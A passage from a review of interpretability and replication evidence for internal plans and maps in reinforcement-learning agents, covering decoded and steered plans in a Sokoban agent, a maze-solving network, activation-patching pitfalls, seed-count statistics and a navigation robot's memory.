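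These are selected examples, many from levels that the researchers designed for the purpose. Their measurements over 1,000 episodes are better evidence. While the agent waited for five steps, its network updated 15 times, and the decoded plan became a better predictor of the agent's later actions. Another test used levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs to enter. The agent could solve at least half of the levels with the shortest corridors without waiting, but it needed to wait three steps to solve at least half of those with the longest. This is consistent with a search that works backward from the far end of the corridor.

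### Changing the plan

This leaves open whether the decoded plan affects the agent's moves. Bush and colleagues tested this in levels with a short and a long solution, where the agent normally takes the short one. They made 25 levels of each of two types and rotated or mirrored them to get 200. In Agent-Shortcut levels, the agent can walk to the boxes by either of two paths. In Box-Shortcut levels, it can push one box to a target by either of two routes.

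The directions came from the decoders. To write "never" at a square, the researchers added the decoder's weights for "never" to the 32 numbers at that square. They did this at every step for the squares on the short route. They also wrote a direction at the start of the long route, until the agent had taken it. An intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random directions of similar size at the same squares.

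| Layer | Agent-Shortcut, decoded | Agent-Shortcut, random | Box-Shortcut, decoded | Box-Shortcut, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% ± 32.7 | 56.2% | 31.5% ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% ± 36.8 | 72.7% | 30.9% ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% ± 37.9 | 80.6% | 4.1% ± 5.4 |

The decoded directions worked much better on average, but the random ones did surprisingly well. The figures after "±" are standard deviations over five sets of random directions. The averages are around 30% and the standard deviations are above 30 points, so at every layer at least one of the five sets must have succeeded in more than half of the Agent-Shortcut levels. Any disturbance to the squares on the short path may sometimes be enough to drive the agent onto the long one.

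Another experiment supports the same conclusion. When the researchers left the short route alone and only wrote a direction at the start of the long one, the success rate fell sharply in Agent-Shortcut levels and less in Box-Shortcut levels. The best evidence in the table is therefore the Box-Shortcut result at the third layer, where the decoded directions succeeded in 80.6% of levels and the random ones in 4.1%. A stricter control would add a real decoded direction with the wrong content, such as "up" where the long route requires "right".

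The results of a further experiment are even harder to explain as disturbance. The researchers made 200 levels in which the agent had to push a box away from the entrance to a corridor before entering it. Without waiting time, the agent solved none of them. When the researchers wrote suitable arrows into its hidden state, it solved levels it had failed. A random disturbance could make an agent abandon its usual route, but is unlikely to make it choose the one push that solves the puzzle.

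The same experiment shows that the best place to decode a plan may not be the best place to change it. Box pushes were easiest to decode at the second layer. But in the corridor levels, writing only a box push into that layer worked no better than writing in random directions. Intervening there with the agent's own later step into the corridor worked very well. At the third layer, the box push worked much better than the agent's step. A team that tested only one layer and one kind of content could have missed the effect.

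### Checkpoints and other agents

Bush and colleagues also examined when the plan appeared during training. They saved the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million and trained new decoders on each checkpoint. They then counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels each checkpoint could solve if it first had to wait five steps. This number was strongly correlated with the decoders' performance, so the agent began to benefit from extra time around the time its plans became easy to decode.

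This shows that the architecture alone does not make the plans fully decodable, since early checkpoints have the same architecture. It is weaker evidence that the plans cause the benefit, because many things improve together as an agent learns. Repeating the interventions at each checkpoint would be a better test. If the plans cause the benefit, steering should start to work at about the time waiting starts to help.

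The appendices extend the study to other agents, one of each kind:

| Agent | Training steps | Unseen levels solved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, nine updates per move | 100 million | 84.9% | Plans decodable; steering works, less well for boxes |
| Nine layers, one update per move | 100 million | 94.2% | Plans decodable only at some later layers; steering works with α = 4 |
| ResNet, a network without recurrent memory | 250 million | Not stated | Plans decodable; steering works best for both at the first layer, with α = 4 |
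| Three layers, three updates, playing Mini PacMan | 250 million | Not applicable | Original decoding target fails; a 16-step version works |

These are conceptual replications by the original team. The Mini PacMan result is the weakest. In Mini PacMan, the researchers found little sign of the representation they had looked for in Sokoban, and after some experimentation they settled on a version limited to the next 16 steps. They call the results very preliminary and report no interventions. They also say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

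### Redirecting a maze solver

An earlier study, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), had already steered an agent by editing its activity. Another team had trained the agent to find cheese in mazes, with the cheese always in the 5 by 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner instead.

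About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a grid of 16 by 16 numbers laid out like the maze. The researchers picked out by eye 11 channels with high activity where the cheese was. They then edited only one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage, setting it to 5.5 in one of these 11 channels. The agent often walked towards the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese.

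The control was only partial. The researchers measured it as the geometric mean of the step probabilities along the direct path to a target square. Averaged over all squares in 13-by-13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. On a ten-step path, a value of 0.647 means the agent has about a 1% chance of walking straight to the target, though it can deviate and still arrive. Squares far from the path to the top-right corner were the hardest to target.

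Resampling was a better test, though its result was less dramatic. The researchers replaced the activity of the 11 channels with their activity from another maze, and checked whether the agent's most likely move changed at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. The move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. So the channels affect behaviour largely, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

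The difference was smaller across all squares. Activity from random mazes changed the action probabilities by 1.26% on average, and activity from mazes with the cheese in the same place changed them by 0.88%. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%, so only the selected channels showed the expected pattern. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this effect is weaker than their hypothesis would predict if it were entirely accurate.

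They also made a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activity in a maze without cheese from the activity in the same maze with it. Subtracting this vector made the agent less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a vector for the top-right corner attracted the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. A team that had only added both vectors, or only subtracted both, could have concluded that one of them was irrelevant.

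This study is good evidence that the agent uses the 11 channels, but it is less informative about emergent maps because the cheese and walls are visible in the agent's input image. A channel that marks the cheese may be little more than a cheese detector, and editing it may be much like adding a second piece of cheese to the image. The blind agents would be a harder test because nothing they sense at any one moment shows where the walls are.

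### Unfamiliar states

Both ablation and intervention can put a network into a state that it would never reach by itself.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a wide range of intervention methods often produce internal states that differ from those the network normally produces. These differences can be harmless, but they can also activate normally inactive circuits and produce behaviour that seems to confirm the researchers' hypothesis.

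Bush and colleagues found that steering the Sokoban agent failed when the steering strength, α, was too small. It also failed when α was too large, which they attribute to the hidden state leaving its normal range. Writing to more squares on the long route helped when α was small and hurt when it was large. The nine-layer agent and the ResNet needed directions four times as large as the original agent's. A replication that tried only one strength could therefore fail even if the agent uses its plan.

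### Backups

An agent that remembers both a route and a layout may do just as well after losing one of them, even if it normally uses both. Another part of the network may also take over from the part researchers removed. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues (2023) on language models, in which normally inactive components became active when the researchers ablated another component.

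The maze solver probably tracks the cheese's location in more than one place. Mini and colleagues found that moving the real cheese attracted the agent more strongly than editing all 11 channels, and concluded that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits they had not identified. Switching off one of the 11 channels might therefore change very little.

A recurrent network may also regain information after an ablation removes it. If researchers delete a blind agent's record of a wall only once, the agent can bump into the wall again and restore the record. An ablation that has no effect is convincing only if the researchers repeat it at every step and check with a new decoder that the information is gone.

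### Effects through an unrelated pathway

Makelov and colleagues describe a subtler problem with patching only one direction of a network's activity. For example, a hidden state might have two units. The first is 1 if there is a wall on the left and −1 if there is not, but it has no effect on later parts of the network. The second can make the agent turn right, but it is always 0. The agent therefore stores information about the wall without using it.

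The state is (1, 0) with a wall and (−1, 0) without. Copying the whole state from the first case into the second gives (1, 0), and the agent behaves as before. Now suppose that the researchers copy only the part that lies along the diagonal between the two units. The result is

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second unit is now 1, and the agent turns right as if to avoid a wall. This unit causes the turn, but it never normally changes. The diagonal differs between the two cases only because of the first unit, which no later part of the network uses. Together, the two units make the diagonal seem to be where the network represents walls, because it differs between the cases and changes the behaviour.

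Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in language models. In one task, the model had to work out which of two names completes a sentence. A single direction in one layer seemed to encode the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed very little. They do not reject the method altogether. In the same task, they found another direction that did represent the positions and confirmed its role with further experiments.

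*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) reports that Wu and colleagues (2024) dispute Makelov and colleagues' interpretation. Makelov and colleagues themselves mention an alternative, that a layer might contain two directions which both carry the information but normally cancel each other out. They consider this unlikely because it would have to happen in far too many layers.

Tanyel and Ayvaz offer a way to detect the problem without settling that dispute. They prove that if researchers split a state into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole state. In the two-unit example, patching along the diagonal changes the second unit by 1, and patching along the other diagonal changes it by −1. These add up to 0, which is the effect of patching the whole state. A part can therefore have a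 larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the state has an effect in the opposite direction.

In language models, researchers found that directions trained to produce the largest possible effect often have a larger effect than replacing the whole state. In one small model judging film reviews, a learned direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Training the direction to match the effect of the real input, with nothing else changed, removed most of the excess. A larger effect therefore doesn't prove that researchers have found the right direction.

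The Sokoban study is less exposed to this problem than the maze study, because its researchers trained their decoders to predict the agent's behaviour, not to change it. The maze researchers tuned the size of their edits to increase their control over the agent. In both studies, the edits could still act through an unrelated pathway. A useful check on the Sokoban agent would be to run it on a level where a wall blocks the short route, then copy its complete hidden state into a run of the same level without the wall. If the agent takes the long route, a state that the network itself produced has the same effect as the decoded directions.

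### What carries over to another training run

Bush and colleagues repeated their main interventions five times with different decoders on the same agent. The spreads for the decoded directions were 2.4 points or less, so the choice of decoder hardly matters, but these spreads do not measure how much agents differ. The 50 checkpoints also come from one training run, and each of the four additional agents is a single run of a different design.

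Mini and colleagues compared the behaviour of 13 of the 15 trained networks they had access to and found that broadly similar factors influenced whether the agent went for the cheese, but they mainly studied the internal activity of one network. The channel with the same number in another network would probably not track the cheese, because the order of the channels depends on the random starting weights. For the same reason, the Sokoban directions would not transfer to another network.

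A team that retrains either agent therefore has to find the channels or directions again and specify in advance what would count as the same result. For Sokoban, the team could require that directions from newly trained decoders redirect the new agent in Box-Shortcut levels at least 50 percentage points more often than random directions do. For the original agent, the difference is 76 points at the third layer but less than 50 at the first two. This is strong evidence that the original checkpoint uses its plan, but it does not show whether another training run would produce an agent that does.

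## How many trained agents a finding rests on

The claim that agents trained in a certain way form maps is about what happens when training is repeated from new random weights, so each training run is one piece of evidence for or against it. Thousands of walks by one agent can show precisely what that agent remembers, but not whether another agent trained the same way would remember the same things.

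In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) compare an agent to one rat in a maze, and a training algorithm with all its settings fixed to a subspecies of rat. The algorithm produces many agents that are alike in some ways and different in others, so a researcher has to test several of them to describe the algorithm.

### Why extra episodes do not replace agents

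Suppose a team measures how much better a decoder does with a trained network than with an untrained one. It averages this lead over A agents, with E walks each. The agents' true leads vary with a standard deviation of σ_a, and single walks vary around their own agent's average with a standard deviation of σ_w. The standard error of the overall average is then

√(σ_a²/A + σ_w²/(A·E))

More walks shrink only the second term. If σ_a is 5 points and σ_w is 15, one agent with 5,000 walks gives a standard error of 5.0 points. Five agents with 100 walks each reduce it to 2.3 points with a tenth as many walks in total. A team with a single agent also cannot estimate σ_a, so it would probably report only the error from the walks, which is 0.2 points.

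### The main studies, counted in agents

| Experiment | What the researchers repeated | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Memory transplant between blind agents | Pairs of agents | 5 pairs |
| Floor plans decoded from blind agents | 5,000 walks | Not stated |
| Floor plans decoded from the agent with a depth camera | Walks | 1 |
| Plans decoded and altered in the main Sokoban agent | 5 decoder seeds | 1 |
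| The same tests on other Sokoban designs | 5 decoder seeds | 1 of each design |

The transplant finding has the best support. Wijmans and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals over five pairs of agents, and presumably each pair had its own first agent. With the inherited memory, the average SPL was 85.0 ± 1.6. The researchers do not list the five results, but under any of the usual formulas, an interval this narrow means that each pair scored within about 4 points of the average, so at least 81. The controls averaged about 72, so it is fair to count five successes out of five.

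It is harder to tell how many agents the floor-plan result rests on. The appendix describes the decoder's training data as coming from "a trained agent", which may mean one agent or may be loose wording. The p-value of at most 0.00001 does not show how many agents there were, because it comes from comparing walks rather than agents.

Wijmans and colleagues used a single checkpoint from earlier work for the agent with a depth camera. Their contrast between blind and sighted agents therefore depends on one sighted agent, and another seed might have given a clearer result in either direction.

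In their memory experiment, they trained agents with fixed memory lengths, and performance did not rise steadily as the memory got longer. They suspect that longer memories made the training batches too large. Ordinary variation between random seeds could also explain the result, and the appendix does not give the number of runs at each length.

In the Sokoban study, Bush and colleagues trained the decoders with five different seeds on the same agent and got nearly the same results from each. This is expected because the decoders use logistic regression, which has a single best solution that training approaches from any starting point. Some captions in the appendix mention "five independent training runs", which could easily be mistaken for five agents, but these appear to be runs of the decoder.

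The other Sokoban agents are single examples of different designs. They make it less likely that plans appear only in the original design, but they cannot show how often any one design produces plans, or which differences between the agents come from their designs. For example, waiting five steps let the nine-layer agent solve an extra 5.3% of medium-difficulty levels, but the one-layer agent only an extra 0.8%. This gap may come from the design, the seed, or both.

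### What five out of five supports

If a share p of all training runs produces an agent with some property, the chance that n runs in a row all do so is pⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

For five agents this is about 55%. In other words, if only 55% of runs produced such agents, a team would still get five in a row one time in twenty. A single exception lowers the bound considerably:

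| Agents tested | Lower bound if all have the property | Lower bound if all but one do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% |
| 5 | 55% | 34% |
| 10 | 74% | 61% |
| 20 | 86% | 78% |
| 59 | 95% | 92% |
| 93 | 97% | 95% |

Showing with 95% confidence that most agents have a property takes at least five agents. If only half of all runs had the property, four successes in a row would happen 6% of the time and five in a row 3% of the time. The transplant succeeded with all five agents, so it supports the claim that most blind agents trained this way end up with a memory that helps another agent. Supporting the same claim for 95% of them would have taken 59 successes out of 59.

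Even 59 runs would provide little support for the suggestion that mapping is a natural solution to navigation, because that claim covers many designs and tasks.

The calculation also assumes that nobody chose which agents to report based on their results. Patterson and colleagues warn against tuning the seed, which is what a team does when it trains ten agents and reports only the best five. For a map claim, a team can legitimately leave out agents that never learned to navigate if it sets the required navigation score beforehand and reports how many agents it excluded.

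Counting successes ignores the size of the effect. In the transplant, the five pairs differed from each other by much less than their lead over the controls, which is additional evidence. A tolerance interval can use this evidence to give a range that should contain the results of a given share of all the agents an algorithm would produce. Unlike a confidence interval, which describes only the average, it doesn't shrink towards zero width as the number of agents grows, because the agents themselves differ.

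If the SPL of such pairs follows a normal distribution, and the published interval comes from the standard formula for small samples, then with 95% confidence at least 90% of all pairs would score between about 79 and 91. Nearly all of them would beat the controls' average, which is a much stronger conclusion than 55%. But it depends on the scores being normally distributed, which five results are too few to check. Without that assumption, it takes 46 agents to have 95% confidence that the range from the lowest score to the highest covers at least 90% of pairs.

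### What is known about variation between seeds

Reinforcement learning agents' scores often do not follow a bell curve. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 agents with DQN, a widely used algorithm, on the Mountain Car task. Most scored near −450 and a smaller group scored near −250, so the average of about −425 describes neither group well.

If maps behaved like this, some agents might form a map and others might navigate by a different strategy, and the average decoding score would hide the difference. Publishing every agent's score would reveal it and take almost no extra work.

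In another task, PuddleWorld, about 5% of DQN's runs went very badly. The chance of seeing none of these failures is about 60% with ten runs and 77% with five. A researcher who saw none would overestimate the average and underestimate the variation. Patterson and colleagues found that about 20 runs were enough for accurate confidence intervals in this case, and 30 for an accurate average.

Concern about how many trained agents a finding rests on goes back at least to 2018. Patterson and colleagues cite Henderson and colleagues (2018) among those who showed that popular algorithms are sensitive to their settings and to details of the code, and that common practice produces weak statistical evidence. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to calculate the number of seeds needed to compare two algorithms, and shows that the usual tests can have different error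 rates than expected when their assumptions do not hold.

Agarwal and colleagues (2021) proposed the interquartile mean, a summary that works better with few runs. It drops the highest and lowest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. Patterson and colleagues consider it most useful for combining results across many tasks, but object that within a single task it can remove the failures a reader should know about. This objection is especially serious for claims about maps. An agent that navigates well without a map would be the most informative agent in the study, but it would look like an outlier among agents that have one.

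Patterson and colleagues also repeated a well-known comparison involving the Soft Actor-Critic algorithm, using 30 runs where the original paper used 5. Their average was lower than the published one, and their spread was wider. Seeds explain only part of these differences. Both studies measured spread as the distance between the best and worst runs, which cannot shrink as runs are added, and the original code contained choices that the paper did not mention.

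These results are all about performance, and a representation could vary more or less than performance does. In the large retraining test of grid cells, one group of settings produced grid-like units with one seed but not with two others.

Training many agents takes a lot of compute, so Patterson and colleagues advise researchers to choose an environment in which they can run a complete experiment with the compute they have. Researchers studying internal maps could train 60 agents in small artificial mazes, then five more in scanned houses. The first 60 would show how often maps form in the mazes, though the rate might be different in houses.

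### A bootstrap over agents and episodes

The bootstrap is a way to estimate uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data at random, with repeats allowed. Patterson and colleagues recommend it as the default for most comparisons and apply it to whole runs. A map study has walks within agents, so it needs two levels:

1. Draw as many agents as the study has, with repeats allowed.
2. For each agent drawn, draw as many of its walks as it has, again with repeats allowed.
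3. Calculate the average over all these walks.
4. Do this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

Suppose that five agents, with 1,000 walks each, have average leads of 26, 23, 21, 19 and 11 IoU points over their untrained controls. The overall average is 20. If a team pools all 5,000 walks and resamples them as if they were independent, the 95% interval runs from about 19.6 to 20.4 (assuming again that single walks vary by 15 points). The two-level bootstrap gives about 15 to 24. Its interval is wider because it estimates the average lead for agents trained this way, not just for these five.

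If all the agents walk through the same test houses, a house with an unusual layout affects all their scores. In that case, the team should also draw a set of houses in each repetition and use that set for every agent.

The bootstrap only reuses the agents that the team trained, so it cannot make up for a small number of them. If all five agents have a map, every agent in every resampled set will have one too.

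A team that saves the random weights from the start of each training run can use them as an untrained control for that agent. Subtracting the control's score from the agent's score on the same walks removes some of the variation unrelated to training, which can make the comparison more precise.

### Comparing networks whose units do not correspond

Units in different training runs have no common order, as with the maze solver's channels, and different runs can spread the same information over different combinations of units. This does not matter for most map claims, because researchers can repeat the whole test on each agent with a new decoder.

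Researchers can also test whether two agents store the layout in the same way by comparing distances between hidden states instead of the states themselves. They lead both agents along the same walks and record the hidden states at the same moments. For each agent, they then calculate the distance between the states at every pair of moments, and check whether the two sets of distances agree.

For example, suppose that two agents have two units each, and researchers record three moments:

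| Moment | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 2 | (3, 0) | (0, 3) |
| 3 | (0, 4) | (4, 0) |

Agent B has the same representation as agent A, but with its units swapped. The distances between the three states are 3, 4 and 5 in both agents, but the agents look unrelated if you compare only their first units, which have a correlation of −0.5.

A common measure based on the same idea is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y hold the two agents' hidden states, with one row per moment and one column per unit, after subtracting each unit's average. Then

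CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The result is 1 if one set of states is a rotated or rescaled copy of the other, and 0 if no unit in one agent is correlated with any unit in the other.

Blind agents receive their coordinates at every step, so any two of them will probably have similar hidden states at similar positions even if neither has a map. High similarity between them can therefore be misleading, and researchers should also calculate the similarity between untrained networks on the same walks. A stricter test would compare hidden states only at moments when the agent has the same position, heading and goal but has arrived by different routes, because then only the memory of the walk can make the hidden states differ.

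Researchers can also compare two agents by fitting a linear function that converts agent B's hidden states into agent A's, using walks in some of the houses. They then apply A's floor-plan decoder to B's converted states in other houses. If the decoded maps are still good, the two agents represent the layout in forms that differ only by a linear conversion.

The Sokoban agents would be easier to match across runs because their hidden state has the same 8-by-8 layout as the board. Each position in the hidden state corresponds to the same board square in every run, so only the 32 numbers at each position would need translating.

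Low similarity between agents' representations would not count against the claim that the agents have internal maps. One agent might store the walls and another the open space between them, and both could use what they store to find shorter routes.

### Replicability as a property of an algorithm

Theoretical computer scientists use "replicability" for something else. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) gives the definition by Impagliazzo and colleagues (2022). An algorithm 𝒜 receives a random sample S of data and also uses internal random numbers r. It is ρ-replicable if

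Pr[𝒜(S₁; r) ≠ 𝒜(S₂; r)] ≤ ρ

for any two samples S₁ and S₂ drawn independently from the same source. With ρ = 0.05, two runs on different data but with the same r give exactly the same output at least 95% of the time.

*Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (Eaton and colleagues, 2023) and *Replicability in Reinforcement Learning* (Karbasi and colleagues, 2023) adapted this to reinforcement learning. In both, the output is the policy, the rule that determines which action the agent takes in each situation. Two runs in the same environment, with the same internal randomness but different experience, must produce identical policies with probability at least 1 − ρ.

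Ordinary algorithms do not guarantee this, because a small difference in experience can change which action looks best. A proof in *From Generative to Episodic* (2025) illustrates one solution. The algorithm chooses at random, with probabilities that change only slightly when the reward estimates do, rather than always choosing the option with the highest estimate. Both runs use the same random numbers, so they nearly always choose the same option.

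This guarantee requires a lot of data. For one class of algorithms, Karbasi and colleagues prove that the number of samples must grow at least in proportion to

N³ / ((1 − γ)³ε²ρ²)

where N is the number of combinations of situation and action, γ is the discount factor and ε is how far the policy may fall short of the best one. Reducing ρ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes this bound 100 times larger. The algorithms that trained the blind agents and the Sokoban agent carry no such guarantee.

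Even if separately trained agents learned identical policies, that would not settle whether a map claim replicates, because their hidden states could still differ. Identical policies do constrain what the agents remember. If two past walks lead an agent to act differently later, its hidden state has to distinguish them. But the agents could store that difference in different forms, and one could also remember things that never affect its actions.

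The definition also keeps the internal randomness fixed, which in a neural network includes the random starting weights. A claim that agents trained this way form maps has to hold when those weights change. An algorithm could be perfectly replicable in the formal sense and still produce an agent with a map from one seed and an agent without one from another.

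## Replication by other teams and in other agents

Nobody appears to have repeated the blind-agent study. As of October 2026, searches had found no paper in which another team trained new blind agents and then transplanted or decoded their memories, although one of the papers that cite Wijmans and colleagues could include such a test. The outside evidence consists of conceptual replications, in which researchers looked for maps or plans in agents with other senses, tasks or designs. These mainly test how widely the findings apply. They could not reveal, for instance, whether the five original pairs of blind agents were unrepresentative by chance.

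### A robot that can see

The closest test is *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents* (Janny, Poirier and colleagues, 2025), which trained an agent on PointGoal navigation in simulated houses and then had it steer a robot through a real building. The agent receives camera images, a range scan (distances to nearby surfaces from four depth sensors), two estimates of its own position and velocity, its previous action, and the goal's coordinates relative to the starting point. Its memory is the hidden state of a GRU, a recurrent network similar to an LSTM. It chooses among 28 combinations of forward speed and turning speed.

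The team retrained a navigator that Bono and colleagues had introduced in 2024. They trained it for 500 million steps instead of 200 million, fed it angles as sines and cosines, and varied the camera images artificially during tests as well as training. On the real robot, the success rate rose from 40% to about 92%. The new paper has nine authors, including all six from the earlier paper, so this was a retraining by the original team. But none of the nine took part in the blind-agent study, so their work is an independent test of the map claim.

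The researchers trained the agent on reward and also added an output that predicts where the goal lies relative to the robot, which they trained with correct answers from the simulator. This output gives the network no direct training on walls, but it trains the network to keep track of its position, which the blind agents received as an input.

### A local map, or the current view

Janny and colleagues looked for an internal map by training a decoder to use the robot's hidden state to draw an occupancy map of the 3 by 3 metre square around it. They trained the decoder on simulated houses and tested it in the real building and in a simulated copy of that building. They report that the decoded maps align very well with the building, even near doors and transparent walls. Neither the paper nor its supplement describes the decoder or includes an untrained control.

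The drawings may depend little on memory. The square extends only 1.5 metres ahead of the robot and to each side, so the range sensors cover much of it at any moment, and the latest scan enters the hidden state at every step. The researchers' own picture of the errors also suggests this, because the large errors lie in the sensors' dead zone. The robot will often have seen those places a few seconds earlier, before it drove on or turned. If its hidden state held a good map of what it had seen, the decoder should have been able to fill in many of them.

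This is not conclusive, since the decoder may still do better in the dead zone than a guess based on typical buildings. As with the depth-camera agent, a comparison with a decoder that received only the current view would help. Researchers could also blank out the camera and the range sensors for a few seconds before recording the hidden state, so that anything the decoder draws has to come from memory.

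The paper also shows the decoded squares from 14 episodes laid over the floor plan of the whole building, and they match it well. But the researchers placed each square using the robot's position estimates, so the picture would look much the same even if the agent forgot every room as soon as it left.

The other experiments on the hidden state concern plans. A linear decoder predicted the robot's position over the next 20 steps, or about six seconds, with an average error of 0.77 metres. Another decoder reduced the error to 0.44 metres, but for each predicted moment it also received the goal and the action the robot took just before that moment, so its input included part of the future it was supposed to predict. The published comparison lacks the natural baseline, a prediction that the robot keeps its present speed and heading.

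Over longer distances, the researchers found no evidence of correct plans. They describe "tunnel vision", in which the robot tried routes that a person could have seen were blocked. It usually found another way, but a robot with a good map of what it had already seen should make this mistake less often.

### Erasing the robot's memory

Janny and colleagues also tested whether the robot needs its memory by setting the hidden state to zero at regular intervals during real drives. At each reset, they also moved the origin of the coordinate system to the robot's current position and updated the goal's coordinates to match. They argue that zeroing the memory alone could have very undesirable effects, because the robot probably uses its hidden state to work out where the goal is from noisy position estimates.

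| When the memory was zeroed | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Only within 2 metres of the goal (default) | 100% | 63.3 |
| Also every 30 seconds | 85% | 58.9 |
| Also every 10 seconds | 80% | 59.9 |
| Also every 3 seconds | 75% | 55.9 |
| Never | 40% | 32.3 |

The drop from 100% to 75% is weaker evidence that the robot uses its memory than it looks, because the default result of 100% probably comes from a smaller set of episodes than the four results it is compared with. The table's caption gives the test set as 14 episodes, but those four success rates are impossible with 14. Twelve successes would be 85.7%, and eleven would be 78.6%. The four rates correspond exactly to 17, 16, 15 and 8 successes out of 20. The 100% result also appears, with the same SPL, in two other tables whose remaining values fit 14 episodes.

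Elsewhere in the paper, the agent completed an average of 92.5% of its real drives over four sets of 20 episodes. Against that average, zeroing the memory every three seconds lowers the success rate by 17.5 percentage points instead of 25. The result with three-second zeroing is also uncertain, because 15 successes out of 20 give a 95% interval from about 53% to 89%. If all the drives were independent, a gap as large as 17.5 points would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The average SPL over the same four sets was 61.1, with a standard deviation of 5.0, so the SPL with zeroing every 30 or 10 seconds was within the ordinary variation between sets.

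The robot probably does somewhat worse without its memory, but it still reaches most goals with a memory of at most three seconds. The blind agents needed a far longer memory. This difference fits the conjecture of Wijmans and colleagues that maps emerge only where the task has no easier solution, since a robot that can see the next doorway has less need to remember it.

Janny and colleagues report that without its memory, the robot forgets which areas it has explored and gets stuck. This does not show that the memory contained a map, and neither did shortening the blind agents' memories.

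The last row of the table is odd because leaving the memory alone near the goal was far worse than erasing it. The researchers suggest that a fresh memory keeps the robot from stopping too early. Restarting the coordinate system could also explain the improvement, since the goal is then less than two metres from the new starting point and errors in the position estimates have little time to build up. The two explanations are hard to separate because a memory built in the old coordinates would not match the new ones.

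### Smaller navigation studies

Several smaller studies examined the internal representations of agents that navigate simpler simulated worlds. The studies used various tests, and some of the agents learned from other signals as well as reward.

In an early example, *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) describes agents that learned to find goals in 3D mazes while also learning to predict depth and to recognise when they had returned to a place (loop closure). These extra tasks greatly improved learning, and the researchers concluded that the agent had implicitly learned key navigation abilities. But training an agent to recognise places it has already visited teaches it part of what a map would contain, so this is weak evidence about what agents learn from reward alone.

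*Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) simulated a classic experiment in which a rat has to find a hidden platform in a pool, and sorted the agents' paths into five types, from "stuck" to "direct navigation". Agents with more direction-sensitive units navigated directly more often, and the same held more weakly for location-sensitive units. This analysis makes good use of differences between agents, which most studies average away. The result is still a correlation, and training conditions that help an agent navigate could produce such units as a by-product. Luo, Mok and Love found that networks trained to recognise objects also contain place-like units, which is a further reason for caution.

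*A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examined agents that could learn to take a shortcut. Agents with more access to landmarks early in training encoded them more strongly. The encoding then developed further in agents that came to rely on landmarks, regardless of how often they encountered landmarks. This suggests that the representation depends on what an agent uses as well as on what it sees. The result bears more directly on the claim about use than a decoding score from a single trained agent would, but it concerns the encoding of landmarks, which is much less than the encoding of a layout.

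In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), linear decoders recovered a foraging agent's position relative to a fixed origin, up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future. Their accuracy improved over training, while decoders for positions relative to the agent itself stayed at chance level. A slow-moving agent's past and future positions are close to its present one, so some of the accuracy in decoding fixed-origin positions may not require memory or a plan. The decoders recovered only the agent's path, not the layout around it.

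*Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator* (2025) compared an agent with a component modelled on the hippocampus to an LSTM agent. The hippocampus-inspired agent learned to converge on habitual paths from different starting points. The LSTM agent did so less when it had rich visual input, and the study suggests that it was searching for the goal by sight. If so, the two agents differ much as the blind and sighted agents of Wijmans and colleagues do. But the hippocampus-inspired component is built in, so a spatial code in that agent would not show that a generic network develops one.

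*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also decoded grid maps from a language model acting as an agent. The decoders found 83% to 99% of goal cells, but they also labelled several neighbouring cells as the goal. Even on 15 by 15 grids, their top predictions for the positions of the agent and the goal were on average less than two cells off. The maps became markedly less accurate after the model had reasoned about its move. Language models are first trained to predict text, which contains many descriptions of places and grids, so a map in such a model would not show what training on reward alone produces.

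### Plans in separately trained Sokoban agents

The best evidence that separately trained agents develop the same kind of representation comes from Sokoban, although the representation there is a plan, not a map. Guez and colleagues (2019) introduced DRC, the type of network that Bush and colleagues studied, and argued from its behaviour that it plans. It learned from relatively little data, coped with different numbers of boxes, and solved 4.7% more levels when it received the first view of the board ten times before it had to move.

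Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) retrained such a network, following the original setup closely. They found that it often pauses for a few steps before acting, and that its decoded plan changes faster during these pauses. Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC network and found that waiting helps it. The benefit of extra thinking time has therefore appeared again in another team's agent, and researchers can measure it without access to the hidden state.

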